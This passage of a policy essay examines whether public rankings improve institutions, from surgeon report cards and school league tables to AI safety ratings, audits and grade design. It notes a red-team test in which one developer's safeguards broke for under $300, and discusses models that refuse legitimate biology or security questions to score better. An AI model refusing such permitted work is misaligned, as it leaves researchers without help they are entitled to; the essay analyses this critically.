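| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 46 | 51 |

Surgery looks safer, even though five more people die. Adjusting for how ill patients are would remove the apparent improvement if the state recorded everything surgeons could see, but a surgeon examining a patient nearly always knows more than the state's database contains.

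Dranove and colleagues therefore looked at everyone over 65 on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons have little influence over who has a heart attack. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after publication with the change in other states over the same years:

effect of publication = (after − before in the two states) − (after − before elsewhere)

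Judged by how much hospitals had spent on each patient in the year before treatment, bypass patients in the two states became about 4–5% less sick relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Heart-attack patients as a whole did not become healthier, so surgeons were probably choosing different patients.

The number of bypass operations rose, but only among healthier heart-attack patients, who gained little from them. Among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, by 0.8 points.

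When Dranove and colleagues counted only patients who had bypass surgery, as the earlier studies had, they found that the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. So the same records can support either side, depending on which patients a researcher counts.

The study's evidence that surgeons avoided sicker patients is stronger than its evidence that the reports did harm overall. Many surgeons admitted avoiding these patients. The finding of overall harm assumes that New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trend as other states, but hospitals in those two states may have changed for other reasons. Peterson and colleagues also found that New Yorkers had not become more likely to leave the state for surgery, as they might have if surgeons were refusing many patients. The study covers at most the first four years, so it could have missed slower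 benefits. The sickest patients were already going to teaching hospitals more often, a possible benefit because those hospitals may be better at treating them.

Public reports may not have caused the fall in deaths either. William Ghali and colleagues (1997) found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which published no such reports. In Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont, surgeons compared results privately and visited each other's hospitals to learn from them. Gerald O'Connor and colleagues (1996) reported that deaths there then fell to 24% below the expected number. This is evidence for the private approach, but like New York's early results, it lacks a comparison group.

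### Schools in Wales and New York

Abolishing a ranking can also reveal its effects. Wales stopped publishing its secondary school league tables in 2001, but England kept them. In *A Natural Experiment in School Accountability* (2013), Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change. They estimated that abolition lowered the average Welsh pupil's results by almost two grades in total across the exams taken at 16, equivalent to getting Cs instead of Bs in two subjects. The top quarter of schools showed no significant effect, so the tables had mainly put pressure on the other schools.

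The two countries also began to diverge in other ways around that time, because Wales had just gained control over its own schools. Burgess and colleagues accounted for some of these differences, including funding, but nobody can rule them all out by comparing only two countries. Because the English tables counted exam grades, some of England's advantage could also reflect schools steering pupils towards easier qualifications.

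In November 2007, New York City gave its elementary and middle schools grades from A to F, based on a numerical score. Jonah Rockoff and Lesley Turner's *Short-Run Impacts of Accountability on School Quality* (2010) compared schools just below a cut-off with schools just above it, which were almost the same apart from their better grade. Schools with low grades had better results in English and mathematics on tests taken two to four months after the grades came out, without testing a smaller share of their pupils.

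Families could hardly have changed schools in large enough numbers by then to explain the gains. Principals had strong reasons to act because the city could replace them or close their schools, so the study is better evidence for the effect of grades with penalties than for the effect of grades alone. The gains may also reflect test practice more than learning.

Researchers could in principle study AI developers in the same way. For example, OpenAI's score in the July 2026 AI Safety Index fell just short of a C+, and they could ask whether OpenAI improved more than it would have with a C+. But the index covers only nine developers, whereas Rockoff and Turner had hundreds of schools near the cut-offs.

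Rankings can change how institutions use their money and staff time. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe how the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking changed American law schools. They interviewed deans, professors and other staff, many of whom thought the ranking was a poor measure but felt they could not ignore it. The magazine counted students' admission test scores, so schools moved scholarship money from poorer applicants to those with high scores. It also counted how many graduates had jobs, so careers staff tracked down former students during time they could have used to advise current ones. Schools could do all of this without being dishonest. Over time, deans who at first treated the ranking as an outside nuisance could come to use it to judge their schools' own plans.

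The law school ranking could also be self-fulfilling. Part of the score came from a survey in which academics and lawyers rated schools' reputations, and many of them knew little about most of the schools except their previous ranks. Something similar might happen in the AI Safety Index, since six of the seven July reviewers had graded most of the same companies in December. They knew far more about the developers than a typical lawyer knows about a distant law school, but they could still easily remember which company had placed first.

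Some researchers have concluded that it is better not to publish rankings. In *Measuring success*, a British Academy report on education and policing, Foley and Goldstein (2012) found little good evidence about league tables and suggested that institutions might avoid some of the side effects by using the tables only internally. But in Wisconsin, most hospitals with low obstetric scores did little about bleeding after delivery when only they knew their results.

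### Who could put pressure on AI developers

Customers' choices probably give AI developers less reason to improve their safety rankings than patients' choices give hospitals. A business can often switch to another developer's model more easily than a patient in Madison could switch hospitals. However, a patient who chooses a safer hospital reduces their own risk, whereas most of the people an AI-assisted biological attack would kill are not the developer's customers. A company choosing a model to write its software therefore has little selfish reason to pay more for a developer with better safeguards against such an attack. It has more reason to care whether the model leaks its data or deletes its files, but the overall grades contain little information about that.

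A developer's own researchers are a more promising audience because they are hard to replace, many of them worry about the risks, and they can take a job elsewhere. They usually know more about their employer's safety practices than any rater does, so a grade may be useful to them mostly for persuading managers. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he gave no example and has an obvious interest in believing it.

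Investors might care about a bad grade if it predicted lawsuits, fines or the loss of government contracts. But a safety measure can reduce profits even when it is good for the world, so some investors could take a low grade as a sign that a company is moving faster than its rivals.

Unlike these groups, legislators can make a practice compulsory, and they do not have to trust a ranking's order to do so. A finding that most developers have no whistleblowing policy is a reason for a law even if nobody can tell which developer is safest. Such a law would also bind developers that do not care about their reputations.

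The information route is also limited because a developer already knows most of what the AI Safety Index reports about it, having published the information or given it to the institute. A hospital could learn from the Wisconsin report how its patients had fared compared with patients elsewhere, which it could not easily have worked out alone. A developer may still learn from the index what its rivals do, or that experts consider its plan inadequate.

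### What changed after the AI ratings

The best evidence that an AI rating changed what developers do comes from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 2024, 14 developers sent reports to the index's team, disclosing much that had not been public before. They wrote the reports at the team's request, so the index very probably caused at least some of this disclosure.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in the same year, and some developers may have been preparing the same information for regulators. A comparison group of similar developers that nobody had scored or contacted would help separate the two influences. The companies that declined to take part cannot serve as that group, because they were probably less willing to disclose information to begin with. The improvement did not last, since the average score fell in 2025. A developer can also describe its data and computing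 power more fully without changing how it builds or tests a model.

The evidence that rankings changed whistleblowing policies is thinner. The Summer 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and Anthropic had published its own by July 2026. The index may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, since it had marked developers down for keeping their policies private. But a California law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies took effect in January 2026, and a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers had been campaigning for companies to publish. OpenAI's policy is even weaker evidence of the index's influence, because the index's 2025 text says that OpenAI published it after journalists revealed restrictive terms in its agreements with departing staff.

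The other seven developers in the July table had not published a policy. Their grades had been at least as bad as Anthropic's, so grading alone cannot have been enough to make a developer publish one. Meta and Google DeepMind revealed more about their arrangements, partly in survey answers that the Future of Life Institute publishes. As with the transparency reports, the clearest effect was on what developers told the rater.

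Even participation in the index's survey may have stopped growing. Tegmark told Axios that there was little interest at first but that more than half of the companies took part in the latest survey. Five of eight took part in December, and five of nine the following July. Mistral, which came last, did not reply to the survey, and told Axios that the index's approach penalises companies that let others download and adapt their models. Wisconsin's hospitals also complained about the method used to rank them, but most of the low scorers then improved, and Mistral's next grade may show whether it does too.

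Developers have also been publishing fuller safety frameworks. All five American-owned developers in the index have one, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they published or updated them as deadlines under American and European laws approached. The other four (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have none. The institute graded all nine, so its grades alone cannot explain why only the American-owned developers published frameworks.

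Legal pressure is a plausible reason for the recent updates, but not for the first versions. All five developers had published at least a draft before California passed its law in September 2025, and Anthropic published its first version in 2023, before the index existed. A pledge at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which committed companies to publishing a framework by February 2025, probably accounts for some of the first versions. But Mistral and Z.ai signed the same pledge and still have no framework.

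The American companies also have more money and mostly stronger models, so it is hard to settle on a single explanation. The most useful comparison would be with ungraded American developers of similar size that face the same laws, but the raters already grade nearly all of the leading ones.

It is also hard to tell whether voluntary commitments change what companies do. Wang and colleagues found that the companies that signed the White House commitments earliest tended to score highest on keeping them. Signing may have changed what those companies did, or companies that already did these things may have been the most willing to sign. The White House had not set up a system for checking, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed.

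### The weakened promises to pause

Reputation does not seem to influence developers strongly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, even though these promises were public, easy to understand and important to the people grading them.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe similar changes at four companies. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Its February 2026 policy promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar protections. The reviewers say that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has backed away from its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's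 retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

A developer could defend the change on safety grounds. If only the most careful company pauses, a less careful one may reach the most dangerous capabilities first. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But their proposals require several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that each could verify. None of the companies has promised to pause first, and the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

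The argument has some merit, but developers already had competitors when they made the original promises. Since then, the models have come closer to the thresholds, so keeping a promise to pause would now mean giving up much more. The reviewers point out that if each company may relax its rules whenever another does, all of them can end up with weaker rules than any would have chosen alone.

Repeated grading did not prevent this, perhaps because the grades penalized such changes little or not at all. Anthropic replaced its policy between December and July, but its overall score fell by only 0.01 and it stayed in first place. Meta's grade for its safety framework rose from a D+ to a C- because reviewers liked its more detailed account of possible threats. Even if the panel had lowered Anthropic's framework score by a full point, its overall score would have dropped by only one-sixth of a point,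 or about 0.17, and it would still have been ahead of OpenAI. A loss of that size would matter little to a company deciding whether to give up months of progress.

Rankings are especially bad at discouraging developers from weakening their safety commitments when their rivals do the same. If the top four developers all weaken the same promise and lose the same number of points, their grades can fall but their order doesn't change, so a company that cares mainly about being ahead of its rivals loses nothing.

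None of this proves that the ratings had no effect. Without them, developers might have dropped the promises earlier or more quietly. Competition is the most obvious explanation for the weakening, but the law may have contributed. California's fines for violating a framework give a developer's lawyers a reason to replace a firm promise with a vague one. Separating these causes would require comparable developers that made the same promises but that nobody graded, and there are none.

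The episode indicates a rough limit on the ratings' influence. Developers have answered surveys and published documents after raters asked them to, which requires little of them, but there is no similar evidence that a grade has made a leading developer accept a large commercial sacrifice.

### Whether a good grade can do harm

A ranking could also make matters worse by reassuring people. Some developer has to come first, and readers may take "first in safety" to mean "safe". *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), an article on the July index, began by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts, although the panel had given it a C+. The article was highly critical of Anthropic's military work and used the phrase for contrast, but it shows how easily a place in a ranking can replace the grade.

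Most headlines about the July edition emphasized the industry's failures and would hardly have reassured a reader who saw nothing else. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) and Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) led with those failures, as did Axios and eWeek. The low absolute grades probably contributed, because it is hard to write a positive story about an industry in which no company gets a B.

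Headlines about a ranking don't show that it changed public beliefs, though, and nobody has surveyed the public before and after an AI ranking as Hibbard and colleagues did for hospital ratings in Wisconsin. Their results are mildly encouraging. People in Madison were better at identifying the low-rated hospitals than the high-rated ones, so a bad grade may stay in memory longer than a good one.

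The greater danger may be that a ranking weakens the case for regulation. A developer could tell legislators that outside experts already inspect it and that it leads the field. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about voluntary commitments, which can give the impression that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. A legislator who wants to avoid a fight with a large industry might gladly accept that impression.

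So far, there is little sign that the ratings have reduced the demand for laws. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI since the ratings began, and the July panel called for outside verification in place of self-governance. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a political fund opposed to AI regulation was struggling and faced an electorate that wanted more of it. This evidence shows that the demand persists, but not whether it would have been stronger without the ratings, and voters had many other reasons to worry about AI.

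Developers could also respond as some heart surgeons did, by turning away the cases most likely to hurt their results. A biologist studying a dangerous virus and a security engineer testing a bank's defences both ask questions that look like an attacker's. A developer whose model refuses all such questions will do better on a test that counts only harmful answers, but the biologist and the engineer must then work without the model or use one with weaker safeguards. Nobody has measured whether AI ratings have this effect. Researchers could look for it among surgeons in New York because hospitals keep records of heart-attack patients whether or not they have surgery, but there is no public record of the people a model wrongly refuses.

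## Design choices that make a ranking informative

In an informative ranking, a developer's place should change little if it rewrites its documents and changes nothing else. The order should also stay the same if other equally qualified reviewers grade the same evidence.

A developer can raise its rank in the AI Safety Index by publishing documents. DeepSeek, for example, could rise from eighth place to seventh or even fifth by publishing two policies. Only the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, can begin to check whether other graders would reach similar results, because it keeps the individual grades confidential. SaferAI's ratings depend entirely on documents, so Cohere could go from last to first by copying other companies' text. Gray Swan and FAR.AI do much better on both counts because they test how models respond to attacks. Editing a policy does not change those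 responses, and another tester who repeated an attack should get a similar result. However, their tests cover only a small part of safety.

A ranking can pass both tests and still be useless as a measure of safety. Alphabetical order, for example, passes because it does not depend on documents or reviewers. The first test does not apply to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, because that index measures what developers publish.

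A rater could run an experiment to test whether its reviewers are grading a developer's practices or the writing that describes them. Its staff would write two grading sheets describing the same practices at an invented developer, one quoting polished policies and the other containing plain notes. If reviewers gave the first a C and the second a D, the difference would be due to the writing.

### Groups instead of places

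The easiest improvement is to stop publishing ranks that the scores cannot support. Goldstein shows 95% intervals for 266 English schools, and about half of the intervals include the average. A fair table of those schools would have three groups: above average, below average and too close to tell.

In September 2025, NHS England, which runs England's health service, began publishing league tables of 205 hospital, mental health and ambulance trusts. It groups the trusts into numbered segments by performance but also ranks each one against others of its type, so newspapers could still name a best hospital trust (Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital) and a worst (the Queen Elizabeth in King's Lynn).

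The next table presents the July 2026 AI Safety Index in groups, without individual ranks. Its ranges are based on the illustrative reviewer error used earlier, so the institute would have to replace them with ranges based on actual reviewer error. Two developers clearly differ if their ranges do not touch. Developers within each group are listed alphabetically.

| Group | Developer | Plausible score | Answered the survey |
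|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Anthropic | 2.4–2.9 | Yes |
| Higher | Google DeepMind | 1.8–2.3 | Yes |
| Higher | OpenAI | 2.0–2.5 | Yes |
| Middle | Meta | 1.1–1.6 | Yes |
| Lower | Alibaba Cloud | 0.6–1.1 | No |
| Lower | DeepSeek | 0.2–0.7 | No |
| Lower | Mistral | 0.1–0.6 | No |
| Lower | xAI | 0.4–0.9 | No |
| Lower | Z.ai | 0.6–1.1 | Yes |

Meta is in its own group because it is hard to place. Its range touches those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and a stricter margin that allows for all 36 comparisons would not separate it from Google DeepMind either.

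The groups still put 23 of the 36 pairs of developers in order. A reader would no longer attach much importance to Mistral's last place or Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud. But the groups hide some differences that are probably real. Anthropic's range lies entirely above Google DeepMind's, and someone choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI would want to know that Anthropic is more likely to deserve the higher score. Printing the ranges preserves some of this information.

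Grouping developers also affects their incentives. Anthropic could not reach a higher group by improving, while a developer just below a boundary would have a strong reason to find a few extra points. The institute should therefore keep its absolute grades, which at least show that the best group only earned Cs. None of the main AI safety ratings prints error ranges for its overall scores, although the capability leaderboard Arena does.

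### Showing how far reviewers agree

To calculate real ranges, the institute would need to analyse its reviewers' individual grades. If r is the reliability of one reviewer's grades, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between any two reviewers' grades is 0.6, the average of seven reviewers' grades has a reliability of 0.91, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.82. The difference matters because the Future of Life Institute does not say how many reviewers graded each domain.

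Publishing all the grades could make reviewers more cautious. The seven reviewers' names are public, and a reader might guess from the comments who gave OpenAI a D. Some reviewers may also depend on developers for research access. It would be safer to publish the number of reviewers for each domain, with the highest and lowest grades they gave each developer. The institute could also send the same sheets to a second panel that included people more sceptical of extreme risks, though it would have to find and perhaps pay them.

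Stelling and colleagues publish every score, but only as it stood after their consistency checks, so readers cannot see how often two people scoring separately would have disagreed. Wang and colleagues had two people score every White House commitment, so reporting how often the two agreed would take almost no extra work.

### Separate scores for different kinds of evidence

An overall grade combines what a developer discloses, what it promises, what outsiders have confirmed and how its models perform in tests. A reader who cares about only one of these has to separate it from the rest. Raters could report the four separately, and existing work already makes it possible to do this roughly for three companies.

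| Developer | Disclosure (Transparency Index) | Commitments (SaferAI) | Practice examined by outsiders | Test of safeguards (FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle of 13 | 34% | Several METR reviews, METR's joint pilot | Held |
| OpenAI | Middle of 13 | 33% | METR's joint pilot | Held |
| Google | Middle of 13 | 20% | METR's joint pilot | Broke for under $300 |

The commitments column uses SaferAI's paper, which scored older versions of the companies' frameworks. Even so, the table shows how Google DeepMind differed from the other two companies, which its overall C does not. Google was about as open as they were, but its written commitments were weaker and its safeguards failed a test that theirs passed.

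England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, has made a similar change. It used to sum up each school in a word or two, such as "good" or "inadequate". The government ended these overall judgements for state schools in September 2024, after a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to the suicide of a head teacher, Ruth Perry. Since November 2025, Ofsted has issued report cards with separate grades for at least six areas, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional".

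Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2026* (2026) gives the first official results, from 921 full inspections. In 73% of them, the school got mixed grades, which a single judgement would have hidden. But *Revealed* (2026), an investigation by the education magazine Tes, found that Ofsted judged only 5% of schools to have both strengths and weaknesses. Both figures can be true if most mixed report cards combine "expected standard" with grades only above it or only below it. Neither figure proves that inspectors missed anything, because well-run schools may be good at most things.

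Separate grades are useful only if they measure different things. In 80% of schools, inspectors gave achievement the same grade as curriculum and teaching. If the two had been unrelated, about 40% would have matched by chance. For achievement and personal development, 47% matched, compared with about 36% by chance, so the personal development grade gave parents much more new information. The AI Safety Index may have a similar overlap, since the same three developers lead all six domains. They may be better in all six, or a good impression in one domain may influence grades in the others.

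The new format did not solve every problem. *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026), which used data from more than 3,000 inspections, reported that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades. Those schools may provide worse schooling, or inspectors may not be allowing enough for where pupils start. The University of Birmingham's *Ofsted Report Cards*, based on a review of 435 documents and discussions with people in education, argues that the government and Ofsted should first address the fear and "performative compliance" in English inspection. That fear can persist when schools receive six judgements instead of one.

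An independent evaluation for Ofsted has produced only interim results. Richards and Norris, former inspectors who campaign for a different system, point out in *An Alternative Interim Report on School Inspection* that the evaluation had just 253 responses from schools and did not say how many were from primary schools. In December 2026, Chantler-Hicks reported in *What you need to know from Ofsted's annual report* that more changes were due soon, so it may be hard to evaluate the first version properly.

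A rater can also keep an overall score from hiding a serious weakness by capping or lowering the score, as in American hospital ratings. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, gives hospitals one to five stars. High scores in other areas could make up for a poor safety score, caused for example by a high infection rate. Under CMS rules adopted in 2025, hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety can get at most four stars in 2026, and from 2027 they lose a star. If the Future of Life Institute capped the overall grade at C for any developer below a C- in Existential Safety, Anthropic would drop from a C+ to a C, the same grade as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such a cap makes a serious weakness harder to miss, but the rater has to decide which weaknesses count as serious.

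### Keeping editions comparable

CMS also had problems with an unstable method. Its hospital star ratings originally used a statistical model that set the weights from the data, so they could shift between editions. In 2018, hospitals that previewed their ratings found large changes they could not explain. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago was due to fall from five stars to three. CMS postponed the release, and in 2021 it replaced the model with simple averages.

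A rater that changes its method can score developers by both the old and new rules for one edition. Suppose a developer scored 60 last year, and this year it scores 57 by the old rules and 45 by the new ones. Three points of the fall come from changes at the developer and twelve from changes in the method. If Stanford's team had done this in 2025, readers would know how much of the 17-point fall in the average transparency score came from changes at the developers.

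The Future of Life Institute's panel may have become stricter between editions, even with mostly stable indicators. The institute could check this by asking the new panel to grade the last edition's sheets for three of the developers. A reviewer who grades every domain would then give 18 grades on top of the usual 54, which is a third more work. Reviewers would also have to ignore what they had learned since the last edition, which is difficult.

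### Checks that developers cannot prepare for

The drawback of stable indicators is that developers know exactly what to aim at. A rater can keep a fixed core of indicators to compare editions and choose the rest of its checks at random. For example, after each edition the institute could pick seven of its 35 survey questions at random and ask every developer for proof of its answers.

chance of picking at least one false answer = 1 − (number of ways to pick 7 true answers ÷ number of ways to pick any 7)

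A developer with one false answer would run a 20% risk of being caught, and a developer with five would run a 70% risk. In the earlier example of a company tempted to bluff about its monitoring, building the real system cost the same as lying once the risk reached 20%. The calculation assumes that anyone who asks for proof can recognise a false answer. A nonprofit may lack the access to do that, and it cannot force a developer to respond.

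The evidence for surprise inspections is weaker than their reputation suggests. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) studied American hospitals during unannounced accreditation visits. Of the Medicare patients admitted in those weeks, 7.03% died within thirty days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Staff seem to have been slightly more careful once the inspectors arrived, so even a surprise visit may not show ordinary care. Lars Ehlers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced visits and found no clear difference in how many problems inspectors identified.

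A better approach for AI may be to examine records that staff made before they knew about the check. An auditor could pick a random week from the previous year and ask to see every alert the developer's monitoring system raised that week and what staff did about it. Among existing AI ratings, Gray Swan's comes closest to a surprise check because it keeps its test questions private.

### Verification by auditors

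Such checks require someone with access to developers' private records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes independent auditors who would verify developers' safety claims using non-public information. The proposal has four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much each auditor examined.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
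|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Internal safety documents, records of decisions, samples of logs, staff | Problems outside the samples, careful fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
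| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and sites at short notice | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor tests the model but mostly takes the developer's word for everything else. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the developer's tests to see whether staff ran them as described. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers use, reads the records of the release decision and interviews the people involved. These checks would establish much of what the AI Safety Index's reviewers have to guess from documents.

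Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and say the leading companies should reach level 2 soon. Some recent assessments already reach level 1. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026, but they thought enough investment might make these levels possible during 2027.

They want auditors to assess whole companies because a good result for one product can mislead. A developer may protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed, or test the released model thoroughly while staff use a more powerful one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". An auditor who looked only at the released product would have missed that period.

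The results would also need an expiry date. Under the proposal, a certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model or its safeguards enough to undermine the auditor's conclusion. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. A rater could then treat the refusal as evidence, which is harder to justify when a company ignores a nonprofit's survey.

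Developers could easily afford an audit. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. But nine such audits would cost at least $9 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit rater. Trained people are even scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain, and some work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could gain business from the proposal.

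From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The rule applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting rules, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

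MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates also sought audit requirements in California's and New York's laws but failed to get them. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois rule as a shift from self-reporting to verification. The rule would give raters an outsider's signed statement about whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a kind of evidence that hardly exists now.

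But these audits will not rank developers by safety. Suppose developer P makes ten firm promises in its framework and keeps nine, while developer Q makes three and keeps them all. Q gets the cleaner audit, although P keeps three times as many promises. A ranking based on audit results would reward Q for promising little, so a rater should report how strong the promises are alongside whether the developer kept them. The law also does not require auditors to run their own tests on models. The audits resemble level 2 in access to documents, but may not even reach level 1 in testing.

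Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expects few auditors to qualify at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

### Access and independence

Auditors with the most access to a developer may also be the least free to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers who want access to a developer's next model may feel pressure to soften their findings about the current one. METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, depended on Anthropic's willingness to share private evidence.

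A calculation shows how much such pressure can cost. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious problem. An auditor has a chance f of finding it and then a chance r of reporting it, and never reports a problem that doesn't exist. After a clean report, the chance of a serious problem is

0.3(1 − fr) ÷ [0.3(1 − fr) + 0.7]

| Audit | Chance of finding the problem | Chance of reporting it | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
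|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% |
| Limited access, independent | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| Deep access, under pressure | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Deep access, independent | 80% | 100% | 8% |

With these invented numbers, an auditor who sees everything but reports only half of the serious problems is no more useful than an honest one who sees much less.

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with 473 polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for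 accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment rule contributed by itself. Measuring smoke again is also much easier than reassessing whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Still, the system that failed in Gujarat resembles the one Illinois chose. The Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

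Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay auditors instead, though they do not yet recommend any one of these options. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and a limit on how much an auditor earns from one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Such limits would be awkward for frontier AI, because a firm that audited all nine developers in the AI Safety Index for equal fees, and did no other work, would get 11% of its fees from each.

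Readers also need to know about reviews that never appear. If three of ten reviews are critical and developers block two of those three, the public sees one critical review out of eight. If reviewers had to list every review in a public register before starting, readers would at least know that two were missing. Developers have a growing reason to block or soften criticism because, Cooley warns, audit findings could become evidence against them in court.

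Raters also need conflict-of-interest rules, which would take little effort to adopt. The Future of Life Institute could drop the indicators that reward companies for supporting its own projects, and SaferAI could hand the scoring of companies it has advised to another group.

### Stating what the ranking is for

Many ranking makers do not say which decision their rankings should inform. Goldstein makes this criticism of university rankings, which could be meant to help students choose a degree or to compare universities' research. These purposes need different data. Stelling and colleagues say their ratings could help regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build products on AI models. Regulators may find the ratings useful as they are, because several laws now refer to safety frameworks. A business choosing a model would learn little from the ratings about how that model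 behaves.

NHS England's league tables have the same problem. They help the government decide which trusts get more freedom and which need intervention, but ministers also presented them as information for patients. The scores include finances, and a trust in deficit generally cannot reach the top two segments, however good its care. That may make sense for the government, but it is of little use to someone choosing where to have a hip replacement. The Nuffield Trust and the King's Fund, two health think tanks, both questioned whether the overall rankings would help patients.

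A rater could begin by choosing one kind of reader and one decision for the ranking to inform. A ranking for businesses choosing a coding agent would compare particular models on tests such as Gray Swan's. One for researchers choosing an employer would give more weight to whistleblowing and to whether managers have kept their promises. For legislators, a list of which developers meet each of ten minimum standards might be more useful than any ranking. The disadvantage for the rater is that each list would have a smaller audience. Gray Swan and FAR.AI are already fairly specific about what they test, while the AI Safety Index addresses almost everyone.

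### Whether people read qualified grades

Someone at the Future of Life Institute might object that nobody would report a table of groups and ranges. "Anthropic gets a C+" fits in a headline, and a nonprofit rater's power comes mostly from publicity.

Experiments support part of this objection. Ellen Peters and colleagues (2007), in *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, gave people different versions of information about hospitals. People generally understood more and made better choices when the information left out less important details or made the key measures easier to judge. The benefits were often largest for people less comfortable with numbers. Justine Hastings and Jeffrey Weinstein (2008) found that low-income families in North Carolina chose higher-scoring public schools more often when they received a simple list of schools' test scores.

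But neither study shows that people need letter grades or exact places. A table with three groups is arguably simpler than nine scores with two decimal places. Letter grades can also mislead people. When Rebecca Jacobsen and colleagues (2014) showed people the same school results in different formats, letter grades made the gap between good and bad schools look largest. That effect may help a rater get attention, but it could make it harder for readers to judge how much two developers differ.

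People also seem to tolerate uncertainty better than raters might fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as an unemployment rate, reduced trust in the figure only slightly. Verbal warnings that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. The experiments tested single facts, however, and a reader comparing nine companies may find nine ranges harder to use.

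Foley and Goldstein recommended putting prominent "health warnings" on league tables. If van der Bles and colleagues' results apply here, a specific warning, such as "the scores do not show which of the bottom five is worst", would work better than a general one to treat the ranking with caution. But a journalist may copy the ranking without the warning, so it is safer to leave out any places that the evidence does not support.

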